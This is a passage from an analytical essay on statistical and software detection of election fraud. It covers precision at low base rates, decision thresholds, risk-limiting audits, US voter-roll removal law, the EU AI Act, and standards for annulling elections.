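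When fraud is rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so 90% precision requires a false positive rate of at most about a ninth of b × d. The limit falls to about a nineteenth of b × d for 95% precision and a ninety-ninth for 99%.

### Elections, polling stations and voters

A test of whole elections might detect 80% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flag 5% of the honest ones. In a group of countries where 30% of elections are fraudulent, it would produce 240 correct flags and 35 false ones per 1,000 elections, a precision of about 87%. In a group where only 1% are fraudulent, it would produce eight correct flags and about 50 false ones, a precision of about 14%. To reach 95% precision, its false positive rate would have to be below 1.8% in the first group and 0.04% in the second.

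Suppose again that 1% of polling stations are fraudulent and that a method detects 90% of those. A precision of 95% then requires a false positive rate below about 0.05%, or one honest station in 2,100. In a country with 10,000 stations, that allows about five false flags alongside 90 correct ones. The 5% false positive rate in the earlier example produced 495 false flags.

Identifying ineligible voters is even harder. If one registered voter in 10,000 is ineligible and the software finds every one of them, 90% precision requires a false positive rate of about one in 90,000. In a state with nine million voters, that would mean 900 correct flags and no more than 100 false ones. The rate estimated earlier for SAVE in Texas, one in 30,000, would be three times that limit.

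All these limits depend on a base rate that nobody knows exactly. If one voter in 50,000 is ineligible, the limit falls to one in 450,000. Two people who agree about how a tool performs can therefore disagree about whether to trust its flags, because one thinks fraud is more common.

No single test has to meet such a limit alone. Officials can check the flagged items again by another method and keep only those that fail both times. If each check detects 90% of fraudulent stations and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, the earlier example develops like this:

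| Checks failed | Fraudulent stations | Honest stations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 98% |

However, 27 of the 100 fraudulent stations now go undetected. The calculation also assumes that the checks' errors are independent, which may not be true of two tests on the same vote totals.

### Costs and thresholds

How much precision officials need depends on what they mean to do with a flag. Let p be the probability of fraud once the flag is known, W the cost of acting when there was no fraud, and M the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm from doing nothing when there was fraud. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W from possible mistakes, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Officials should therefore act only if

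p > W ÷ (W + M).

If a wrong action is nine times as costly as a miss, the threshold is 90%. For a flagged item about which officials know nothing else, p is simply the method's precision, so they can put the threshold into the first formula as q. It then becomes

highest false positive rate = [b × d ÷ (1 − b)] × (M ÷ W).

Analysts rarely set their thresholds this way. Bochsler and colleagues say that a test's significance level should in principle reflect the consequences of right and wrong decisions, but that practitioners usually pick a conventional figure such as 5%. They add that nobody can know these consequences before an election, especially in new or troubled democracies, where much depends on whether people accept the result. The weights given to these consequences below, and the base rates, are therefore illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

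| Response | Assumed W : M | Lowest probability of fraud | Assumed base rate and detection rate | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recount one polling station | 1 : 19 | 5% | 1%, 90% | 17% |
| Question a voter | 1 : 3 | 25% | 0.01%, 100% | 1 in 3,300 |
| Remove a voter | 6 : 1 | 86% | 0.01%, 100% | 1 in 60,000 |
| Annul an election | 9 : 1 | 90% | 10%, 80% | 1% |

Recounting one polling station takes a few hours and deprives nobody of a vote, so even a low probability of fraud or error is enough to justify it. The method with 15% precision and the Polish model that was right about a third of the time would both easily meet that standard. A national recount costs far more and may itself make people doubt the result, so it should require a higher probability.

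A letter asking eligible voters to confirm some details takes a little of their time and may worry them. But if officials cancel the registration of anyone who fails to reply, as Denton County did after 30 days, the letter is the first step of a removal, and officials should apply the threshold for removal before sending it.

The ratio for removing a voter comes from counting votes. Suppose 60% of eligible people on the roll would vote and 10% of ineligible ones would. Each wrong removal then loses 0.6 valid votes on average, and each ineligible person left on the roll adds 0.1 invalid votes, a ratio of 6 to 1. This treats a lost vote and an invalid vote as equally bad. Anyone who thinks it worse for the state to take away a citizen's vote will want a threshold above 86%.

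Wrongly removed voters can restore their registrations, as Ohio's secretary of state pointed out. If three quarters of them did so before election day, a wrong removal would lose an average of 0.15 votes, and the threshold would fall to 60%. So a quick and easy remedy justifies acting on weaker evidence, but only to the extent that people use it in time.

For an annulment, p must be the probability that fraud changed the winner, which is lower than the probability that fraud took place. If an alert makes fraud 87% likely, and fraud changes the winner in 30% of such cases, p is only 26%. That is too low to justify an annulment even if a wrong annulment were no worse than a miss. The ratio of 9 to 1 reflects the millions of valid votes that an annulment cancels and the temptation for a losing government to produce its own alerts. Someone who worries more about a usurper governing for years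 could reasonably choose a lower ratio, since a new election gives the rightful winner a second chance.

The inequality compares acting with doing nothing, but officials can often check first. If a hand count can settle the matter within a week, they have little reason to annul an election or remove a voter at a probability of 86% or 90%. The thresholds matter most when officials must decide before better evidence arrives.

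### How much testing a claim requires

If a test has a false positive rate of 3%, the chance that it raises no false alarms in 100 honest elections is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a test that raises none in 100 honest elections could still have a false positive rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. In general, if a test raises no false alarms in n honest elections, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is about 3/n.

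Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators' guidance relies on it. For the limits worked out above, it gives these minimum tests:

| False positive rate to establish | Honest cases needed, with no false alarm |
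|---|---|
| 5% | 60 elections |
| 1% (annulling an election) | 300 elections |
| 0.04% (95% precision where 1% of elections are fraudulent) | about 7,000 elections |
| 0.05% (95% precision for polling stations) | about 6,300 stations |
| 1 in 60,000 (removing a voter) | 180,000 voters |
| 1 in 90,000 (90% precision for voters) | 270,000 voters |

A single false alarm raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the test would need over 50% more cases. If 200 countries each held a national election every two years, 7,000 elections would take 70 years, so nobody can establish such a low rate for whole elections from experience alone.

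One country can supply thousands of polling stations towards these figures, but the rule assumes that the cases are independent. Stations in the same election share parties, ballot design and regional loyalties, so a feature that causes one false alarm may cause hundreds. If a test passes 6,300 stations in one German election, that is little evidence of how often it would raise false alarms in Kenya, or even in the next German election.

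Large samples of voters are easier to obtain. An election office could run its software on 270,000 people whose eligibility it has confirmed from records the software does not use. The sample would need its proper share of naturalised citizens and people who have moved or changed their names, because mistakes are more common among them.

The medical review also raises the question of how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before reporting none. The equivalent question for elections is how we know that the test cases were honest. Vlasikha's ballot bags provided evidence of honesty for only one station. With a single case, the exact calculation is used instead of the rule of three, and it allows for a false positive rate as high as 95%.

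### Risk-limiting audits

An audit of paper ballots can have a known error limit without a long record of past elections. The auditors assume at first that the reported winner lost, and stop only when a random sample of ballots gives strong evidence that the candidate won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. According to Bochsler and colleagues, the audit's error limit holds whether the errors in the count are accidental or caused by an intelligent opponent.

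Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that an audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a limit of 10%, the audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. This does not mean that an audited result has a 10% chance of being wrong, because if the reported winner really won, an accurate hand count can only confirm it.

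Their simplest procedure, a ballot-polling audit, works for a candidate with more than half of the valid votes. It requires only the reported result and access to the ballots:

1. Take the winner's reported share s and subtract a small allowance t, leaving a figure above 50%. Set a running score T to 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random from all those cast, and return it afterwards. Ignore it if it has no valid vote in the contest.
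3. If the ballot is for the reported winner, multiply T by 2(s − t).
4. If it is for anyone else, multiply T by 2(1 − (s − t)).
5. Stop and confirm the result if T exceeds 9.9. Count every ballot by hand if T falls below 0.011. Otherwise, draw again.

Suppose the winner reportedly got 60% of the vote and t is 1%. Each ballot for the winner multiplies T by 1.18, and each ballot for someone else multiplies it by 0.82. If the first 14 ballots are all for the winner, T reaches 1.18¹⁴ = 10.15 and the audit ends. A more typical sample takes longer. After 100 ballots, 60 of them for the winner, T is about 7.3. After 120 ballots, 72 of them for the winner, it is about 10.9, so the audit ends.

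The 10% limit follows from the two multipliers. If the election was really a tie, each multiplier is equally likely at every draw, and their average is 1. The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $9.90 is at most about one in ten. If the reported winner actually lost, the games are worse than fair and the chance is lower. The calculation does not depend on any assumption about turnout, regional loyalties or digits.

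The other kind of error, an unnecessary full hand count, has at most a 1% chance of occurring if the winner's true share is at least 59%. An unnecessary count takes time and money but does not overturn a valid result.

The number of ballots the audit must check depends mainly on how close the contest was. If the winner's true share is 60%, Lindeman and Stark expect the audit to take 120 ballots on average, compared with 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%. The size of the electorate hardly matters. Barack Obama won California in 2008 with 61.1% of the vote, and checking about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots could have confirmed his win.

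Close contests need a more efficient method, the comparison audit, in which auditors check each sampled ballot against the voting system's record of that ballot. At a 10% risk limit and with no discrepancies, they need 4.8 ÷ m ballots, where m is the margin in votes divided by all ballots cast. That is 96 ballots for a 5% margin and 480 for a 1% margin. In 2011, auditors in Merced County, California, confirmed two city contests by checking 198 of the 7,120 ballots, and all 198 matched the system's records.

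### What the audits need

The guarantee depends on four conditions. There must be paper ballots that voters marked or could check. Officials must be able to show that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots since the vote. Otherwise, Lindeman and Stark warn, the audit "might be mere theater". Officials must draw the sample at random in a way that observers can verify, for instance by rolling dice in public to start a published random number generator. They must also be willing to count every ballot if the sample is not convincing.

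Auditors also need a manifest, a list of how many ballots each box or batch contains, to give every ballot the same chance of selection. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, point out that if the errors in this list are about as large as the margin, they can void the audit's guarantee. Auditors cannot take the list from the machines they are checking, so careful auditors count the ballots in every batch. In Fuller and colleagues' model, this counting takes 95% to 99% of the audit time in large states at moderate margins. They propose weighing or measuring the stacks, comparing the results with the machines' figures and counting only a random selection of batches. For a 3% margin in California, they estimate that this would make a ballot-polling audit about 27 times faster.

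Georgia audited whole batches of ballots from the November 2026 elections. State employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to start the selection, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that auditors examined 600 batches with 1,050,204 ballots, covering 20 contests at a 5% risk limit. The audit of the May primary had covered two races, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). The legislature has since widened the requirement and capped the risk limit at 6% for 2026 and 5% from 2028, according to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*.

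The sample reached a million ballots, large for this kind of audit, because the ballots in a batch come from similar voters and often from the same machine, so counting all of them reveals little more than counting a few. For a 1% margin in Connecticut at a 5% risk limit, Fuller and colleagues cite estimates of more than 500,000 ballots for a batch comparison and about 1,200 for a ballot-by-ballot comparison. Georgia's choice of batch comparison is still understandable, because comparing individual ballots requires finding them, and finding one among thousands in random order can mean searching the whole box.

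Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit the same month, after its US Senate race. Sixteen other states conduct similar audits, according to the state's announcement, *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026). The Democrat James Talarico had won by 12 percentage points. A ballot-polling audit with a 10% risk limit could usually confirm a margin that large by checking a few hundred ballots.

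*Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that some conservative activists rejected the Texas audit. Lara Logan, a former television correspondent, called it "worse than useless" because it covers only a fraction of the votes, and asked for a full count and an investigation of voters' eligibility. The podcaster Joe Oltmann wanted a full hand count and every chain-of-custody record. The objection to sampling is mistaken, since a few hundred randomly drawn ballots are strong evidence about a 12-point lead. The concerns about eligibility and custody have more substance, since the audit does not check whether voters were eligible and depends on reliable custody of the ballots.

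### Where nobody can reach the ballots

Defenders of election forensics reply that audits help little where the ballots are inaccessible. The Venice Commission's experts, two of whom have developed forensic methods themselves, agree. Mexico's 1988 ballots no longer exist, and in Russia an audit would depend on the cooperation of the officials under suspicion.

This reply is a good reason to use the tests, but the error rates are still missing. Fraud is probably more common where governments refuse access to ballots, so a flag there should be more likely to be correct than the same flag in Switzerland, if the false positive rate is equally low in both. But without access to the ballots, researchers lack evidence that could show whether the false positive rate is that low.

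The thresholds still offer some guidance. An outsider with only the published numbers can use a flag to decide where to send observers, which tally sheets to request and which poll workers to interview. A mistaken flag does little harm here, so a method may be good enough even if only 15% of its flags are correct. Declaring the election stolen, or imposing sanctions over it, requires a higher probability of fraud than a test with unknown error rates can establish by itself.

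## Who answers for a wrong alert

A wrong alert can lead officials to cancel a voter's registration or a court to annul an election. The law on who must put such errors right is detailed for American voter rolls but patchy for most other uses of automated detection.

### Voter removals in the United States

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 (NVRA), which applies in 44 states and Washington, D.C., gives the most protection to people who may have moved. Under the act, as codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*, a state can remove a voter for moving away only if the voter confirms the move in writing, or ignores a mailed notice and then does not vote through the second federal general election after it. Someone who threw away a notice in January 2027 would stay on the roll until after the November 2030 election, and voting once in that time would keep the registration.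 A federal appeals court ruled against Indiana's Crosscheck policy in 2019 because the policy skipped these steps.

States must also finish any program to "systematically remove" ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal election, which gives eligible voters time to find and correct mistakes. After that deadline, states can still remove voters at their own request or because of death, a criminal conviction or mental incapacity.

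A wrongly removed voter can sue under the National Voter Registration Act. The voter must first notify the state and give it 90 days to correct the mistake, or 20 days if the violation happened within 120 days before a federal election. No notice is needed if the violation happened within 30 days before the election. A court can order the state to restore the registration, but the Act does not provide for damages.

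The long wait covers only changes of address. A voter whom SAVE flags as a noncitizen depends mainly on the 90-day bar for protection, and the Supreme Court has yet to decide whether the bar applies. The Heritage Foundation argues that it does not, because noncitizens were never eligible to register. The bar has several exceptions, but none for noncitizens. However, the Act's list of permitted reasons for removal doesn't mention noncitizens either, so reading it that literally would keep them on the roll permanently. The purpose of the bar seems a better guide, and it favors applying the bar here, because a citizen wrongly flagged as a noncitizen needs as much time to correct the mistake as one wrongly flagged as having moved.

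Republican officials in Arizona and Ohio also argue that their voter removals are individual, not systematic. An appeals court rejected Arizona's argument in 2025 because the state relied on "comparisons to databases" instead of investigating each person, according to Michigan Public's *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* (2026).

The Supreme Court has twice sided with the officials without settling the question. In October 2024 it let Virginia keep about 1,600 people off its roll, Roll Call's *Supreme Court halts order for Virginia to restore voter registrations* (2024) reported. The Court gave no reasons. Some of the voters Virginia's program had removed were eligible. When the Court revived SAVE in September 2026, the majority treated "individualized inquiries" as lawful during the 90 days, NPR reported. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, saying the majority had not considered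 the harm to recently naturalised citizens.

The majority did not decide whether a state may run its whole roll through a database and then remove the flagged voters one at a time. *In SAVE ruling, Supreme Court signals path to weaken key protection* (Rivas, 2026) reports that Homeland Security officials had already put that theory to Nevada in August, saying they had "kind of already completed the systematic part".

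Federal guidance has moved in the same direction. Under an earlier version, the Justice Department's *Voter Registration List Maintenance*, states had to stop removals "based on systematic list maintenance" 90 days before an election. The October 2026 update of the department's *NVRA List Maintenance Guidance* (2024) changes "based on" to "based only on", which leaves room for removals that begin with a bulk match and add some individual check. The update also warns that matching on first name, last name and date of birth alone, as Crosscheck did, may break the law.

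The Supreme Court was due to hear the Arizona case, *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota* (2026), in December 2026, according to Rivas. One of the two questions in the case is whether a state may cancel noncitizens' registrations within the 90 days. The appeals court's ruling on that question stays in effect in the meantime, the ABA Journal reports. If a bulk search followed by separate removals counts as individual removal, the 90-day bar will offer little protection against matching software, because officials can work through any list one name at a time.

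USCIS, the states and the counties can also blame one another when a SAVE flag is wrong, but the state can at least be sued under the NVRA.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including accuracy testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The annex that lists high-risk uses has an entry on elections, which covers systems intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote. Fraud-detection software is not intended to do either, so the entry does not cover it, even if its mistakes cause some people to lose their vote.

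Other entries may cover some uses, such as the entry on tools that help judges research and interpret facts and the one on tools that help police or prosecutors assess the reliability of evidence. The same fraud model might therefore be high-risk when a prosecutor uses it but not when an election commission does. A simple digit test may fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people have written. The European Commission can add uses to the list in areas the list already covers, which include democratic processes.

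The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027.

EU data protection law fills part of the gap. It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if an official removed every voter the software flagged, the official's signature alone would not make those decisions human.

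### The proof needed to annul an election

Seven weeks after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election, the Venice Commission published *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate elections* (2025). It sets out general standards for such decisions but does not examine the Romanian ruling.

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts* recommends that the highest electoral body decide whether to cancel results and that a top court be able to review the decision. Courts should cancel results on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances and under clear rules, and any cancellation should be a last resort. A decision to cancel should identify the violations and the evidence, and should not rest solely on classified information, according to Radio Romania International's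 *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025).

The Commission's older Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters allows annulment where irregularities "may have affected the outcome", and "may", taken alone, is a low threshold. Austria's Constitutional Court found no evidence of manipulation in the presidential runoff of May 2016, but annulled it because officials had broken the rules for handling nearly 78,000 postal votes, more than twice the winner's lead of 30,863. The statisticians Erich Neuwirth and Walter Schachermayer put the chance that the breaches had changed the winner at less than one in a billion.

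The Austrian court did have proof from witnesses that the breaches occurred, which a statistical alert can't provide. Mebane's largest estimate for Pennsylvania in 2024 exceeded Trump's margin, so if a model's output counted as an irregularity, that estimate alone would have met the Code's test. Courts can avoid this by first requiring proof of what went wrong, from ballots, documents or testimony, and only then asking whether it could have changed the result.

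Kenya's Supreme Court requires more than a balance of probabilities but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 2017 the court ordered the electoral commission to open its computer servers to inspection. The commission did not fully comply, and the court counted this against the commission when it annulled that year's presidential election.

### Brazil's fine for an unfounded claim

In November 2022 the Liberal Party of Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's defeated president, asked the Superior Electoral Court to throw out the runoff votes from nearly 280,000 older voting machines, about 60% of the total. Its consultants had found that the machines' activity logs did not record their individual identification numbers. The defect was real, but other records identified each machine, and the party had no evidence that any vote had changed. The party also pointed out that Bolsonaro had won about 51%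 of the vote on the newer machines, but this comparison would have been informative only if the two kinds of machine had served similar voters.

Voters had used the same machines in the first round, when the Liberal Party won 99 seats in the lower house. The court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, gave the party a day to extend its complaint to that round, but it did not. Moraes dismissed the case and imposed a fine of about 22.9 million reais, then roughly $4.3 million, for litigating in bad faith. He later released two allied parties from the fine, and the full court upheld it against the Liberal Party in December.

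The party's selective request is the best argument for the fine, since anyone who believed the defect had corrupted votes would have doubted those 99 seats too. The procedure is easier to criticise, because Moraes headed the institution that the party accused, judged the accusation and set the penalty. Such a fine might also deter a smaller party with an honest but weak case. Limiting penalties to bad faith reduces that danger, but penalties for lawsuits don't affect people who make their claims only on social media.

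### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Publishing the rules and the code before a search begins lets outsiders find bad rules while officials can still drop them. Anyone who read West Bengal's rule on the ages of grandparents could have pointed out that ordinary families break it. The Election Commission instead sent officials about two dozen unpublished memos. The Reporters' Collective describes an officer whose button for approving some flagged voters disappeared from the software within a day. Publishing the rules would not have revealed every fault, though, because many of the wrong matches came from badly converted names.

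Testing the software beforehand on voters known to be eligible could have revealed those errors. Such tests take time, though, and the new version of SAVE went from testing to use in two weeks. A good result may not hold for next year's data, so the office has to keep repeating the test.

Agencies that test their own software can choose a flattering measure, as USCIS did when it reported 98% accuracy based on manual reviews. Outside auditors would choose their own measure, but the agency controls their access. The NVRA helps a little because it requires states to keep their list-maintenance records open to the public for two years, including who received an address notice and whether they replied. An audit also covers only one version of a program, so it soon goes out of date if the software changes every few days.

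An official who has to decide each case and write down the reasons is less likely to remove a voter on a flag alone, and the written reasons give the voter something specific to dispute. But the reasons can also become mechanical. In one West Bengal district, a data entry operator pasted one of a set of stock phrases, "required linkage is not established", into a voter's file.

Notice and an appeal before polling day can prevent a mistake from depriving anyone of a vote, provided the appeal bodies keep up with their cases, which India's tribunals failed to do. One fallback is to let people with undecided appeals cast ballots that are set aside until the ruling. American provisional ballots work in a similar way, but Michigan Public notes that some go uncounted because of clerical errors.

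When the accuser bears the burden of proof, voters do not lose their registration simply for lacking a birth certificate, and election officials do not have to explain every odd number to a losing candidate. The same rule can also protect a government that hides the evidence. Courts can address this as Kenya's did, by counting a refusal to release records against the authority holding them.

An overall error rate can hide much higher rates for some voters, as it did for minority voters in Wisconsin, so an office should also report errors by group. It also has to decide which error rate matters. Suppose 1% of one group and 0.1% of another are ineligible, and in both groups the software detects 90% of the ineligible voters and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Eligible voters in the two groups are equally likely to be flagged, but precision is about 48% in the first group and 8% in the second.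 Adjusting the thresholds to equalise precision would make eligible voters in one group more likely to be flagged than those in the other. Publishing both precision and the rate of wrong flags for each group would at least show which one the office chose to equalise. Many offices have no record of voters' race or religion and would have to infer it from names, with some mistakes.

Finally, whoever issues a wrong alert should correct it as prominently as they announced it. Mebane withdrew the South Korean paper without a public explanation, so people who had relied on it had no easy way to learn that it contained errors. Even a prominent correction may come too late, since belief in fraud there persisted after the recounts and a Supreme Court ruling. An election office or a university can adopt this rule, but a law that forced private campaigners to publish corrections could restrict free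 speech.

### Whether openness helps fraudsters

Publishing the rules lets fraudsters read them and adapt. Georgescu's organisers told supporters to edit videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. A forger who has read about the last-digit test can use a random number generator. A platform can therefore reasonably keep its exact detection thresholds secret during a campaign, as long as outside auditors can see them.

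The objection to publishing the methods is much weaker for voter rolls. A citizen who knows the matching rules can bring the right document to a hearing, while a noncitizen cannot use them to change a federal citizenship record. Publishing the procedure for a risk-limiting audit does not weaken it either. Officials roll the dice that determine which ballots are sampled only after they have committed to the results, so a cheat who knows the procedure still cannot predict which ballots the auditors will examine.

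### Whether human review means anything

Another objection is that human review becomes a formality when there are millions of flags, and the evidence from West Bengal supports this. The operator who pasted the stock phrases reviewed 300 to 350 cases a day, or about a minute and a half each in an eight-hour day. She also had to check whether the issuer of each document had confirmed it. One office replied that a fire had destroyed its registers, and she did not know what to do. The officers who met the voters at hearings could not approve them there because the software required other officials to clear them first.

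Election officials can avoid this by flagging no more people than staff can properly examine. At ten minutes a case, West Bengal's 13.1 million flags would have taken 1,000 officers about 270 working days to review. The 2,724 flags in Texas would have taken ten officers about six days, so the state could have reviewed its list before sending it to the counties.

An office can also test whether its reviewers catch wrong alerts. It can slip the files of voters it knows to be eligible into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject these files about as often as the others, they are not telling eligible voters from ineligible ones.

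### Wider use, or only for choosing what to inspect

Supporters of wider use can point out that rolls go out of date whether or not anyone checks them, and that the alternatives, such as tips from neighbours or mass challenges by activists, also produce errors. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025) calls driver's licence transactions one of the best opportunities to learn that a voter has moved. It recommends that states replace the outdated technology that delays this information on its way to election offices. Better data would reduce both wrong flags and missed moves.

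Dayaratna wants every state to publish machine-readable vote counts, by polling station if possible, along with the number of registered voters. Members of the public could then run the tests themselves and take any compelling evidence to the authorities. Publishing the data is worthwhile even if most of the tests are poor, because other analysts can use the same files to refute a wrong alert.

The government's main argument for SAVE is its scale. According to NPR, the government told the Supreme Court that the system had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens. Flagging narrows the list from more people than any staff could investigate to a number they could.

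People who want the tools used only to choose what to inspect can cite the same figures. If 22% of the flagged people were citizens, as in the four jurisdictions that the Bipartisan Policy Center studied, the list would include about 6,300 citizens. That is accurate enough for choosing whose records to check, but not for deciding who may vote. The case for this limit is stronger for tests of vote totals, because their error rates are mostly unknown.

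If an alert can only prompt further checking, some ineligible people will vote before staff finish. This limit also offers little to outsiders in a country where the government will not let anyone inspect the ballots.

On balance, the case for confinement is stronger wherever officials have something to inspect, because it gives up little of what supporters of wide searches want. A state can search its whole roll and still remove nobody until a person has confirmed the flag from another record. That takes staff time, which the officials who order the search should have to provide. Confirming flags does not meet every objection to wide searches. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, who blocked the expanded SAVE in June 2026, found that pooling and disclosing sensitive records was itself unlawful, and that harm occurs even if every flag is correct.
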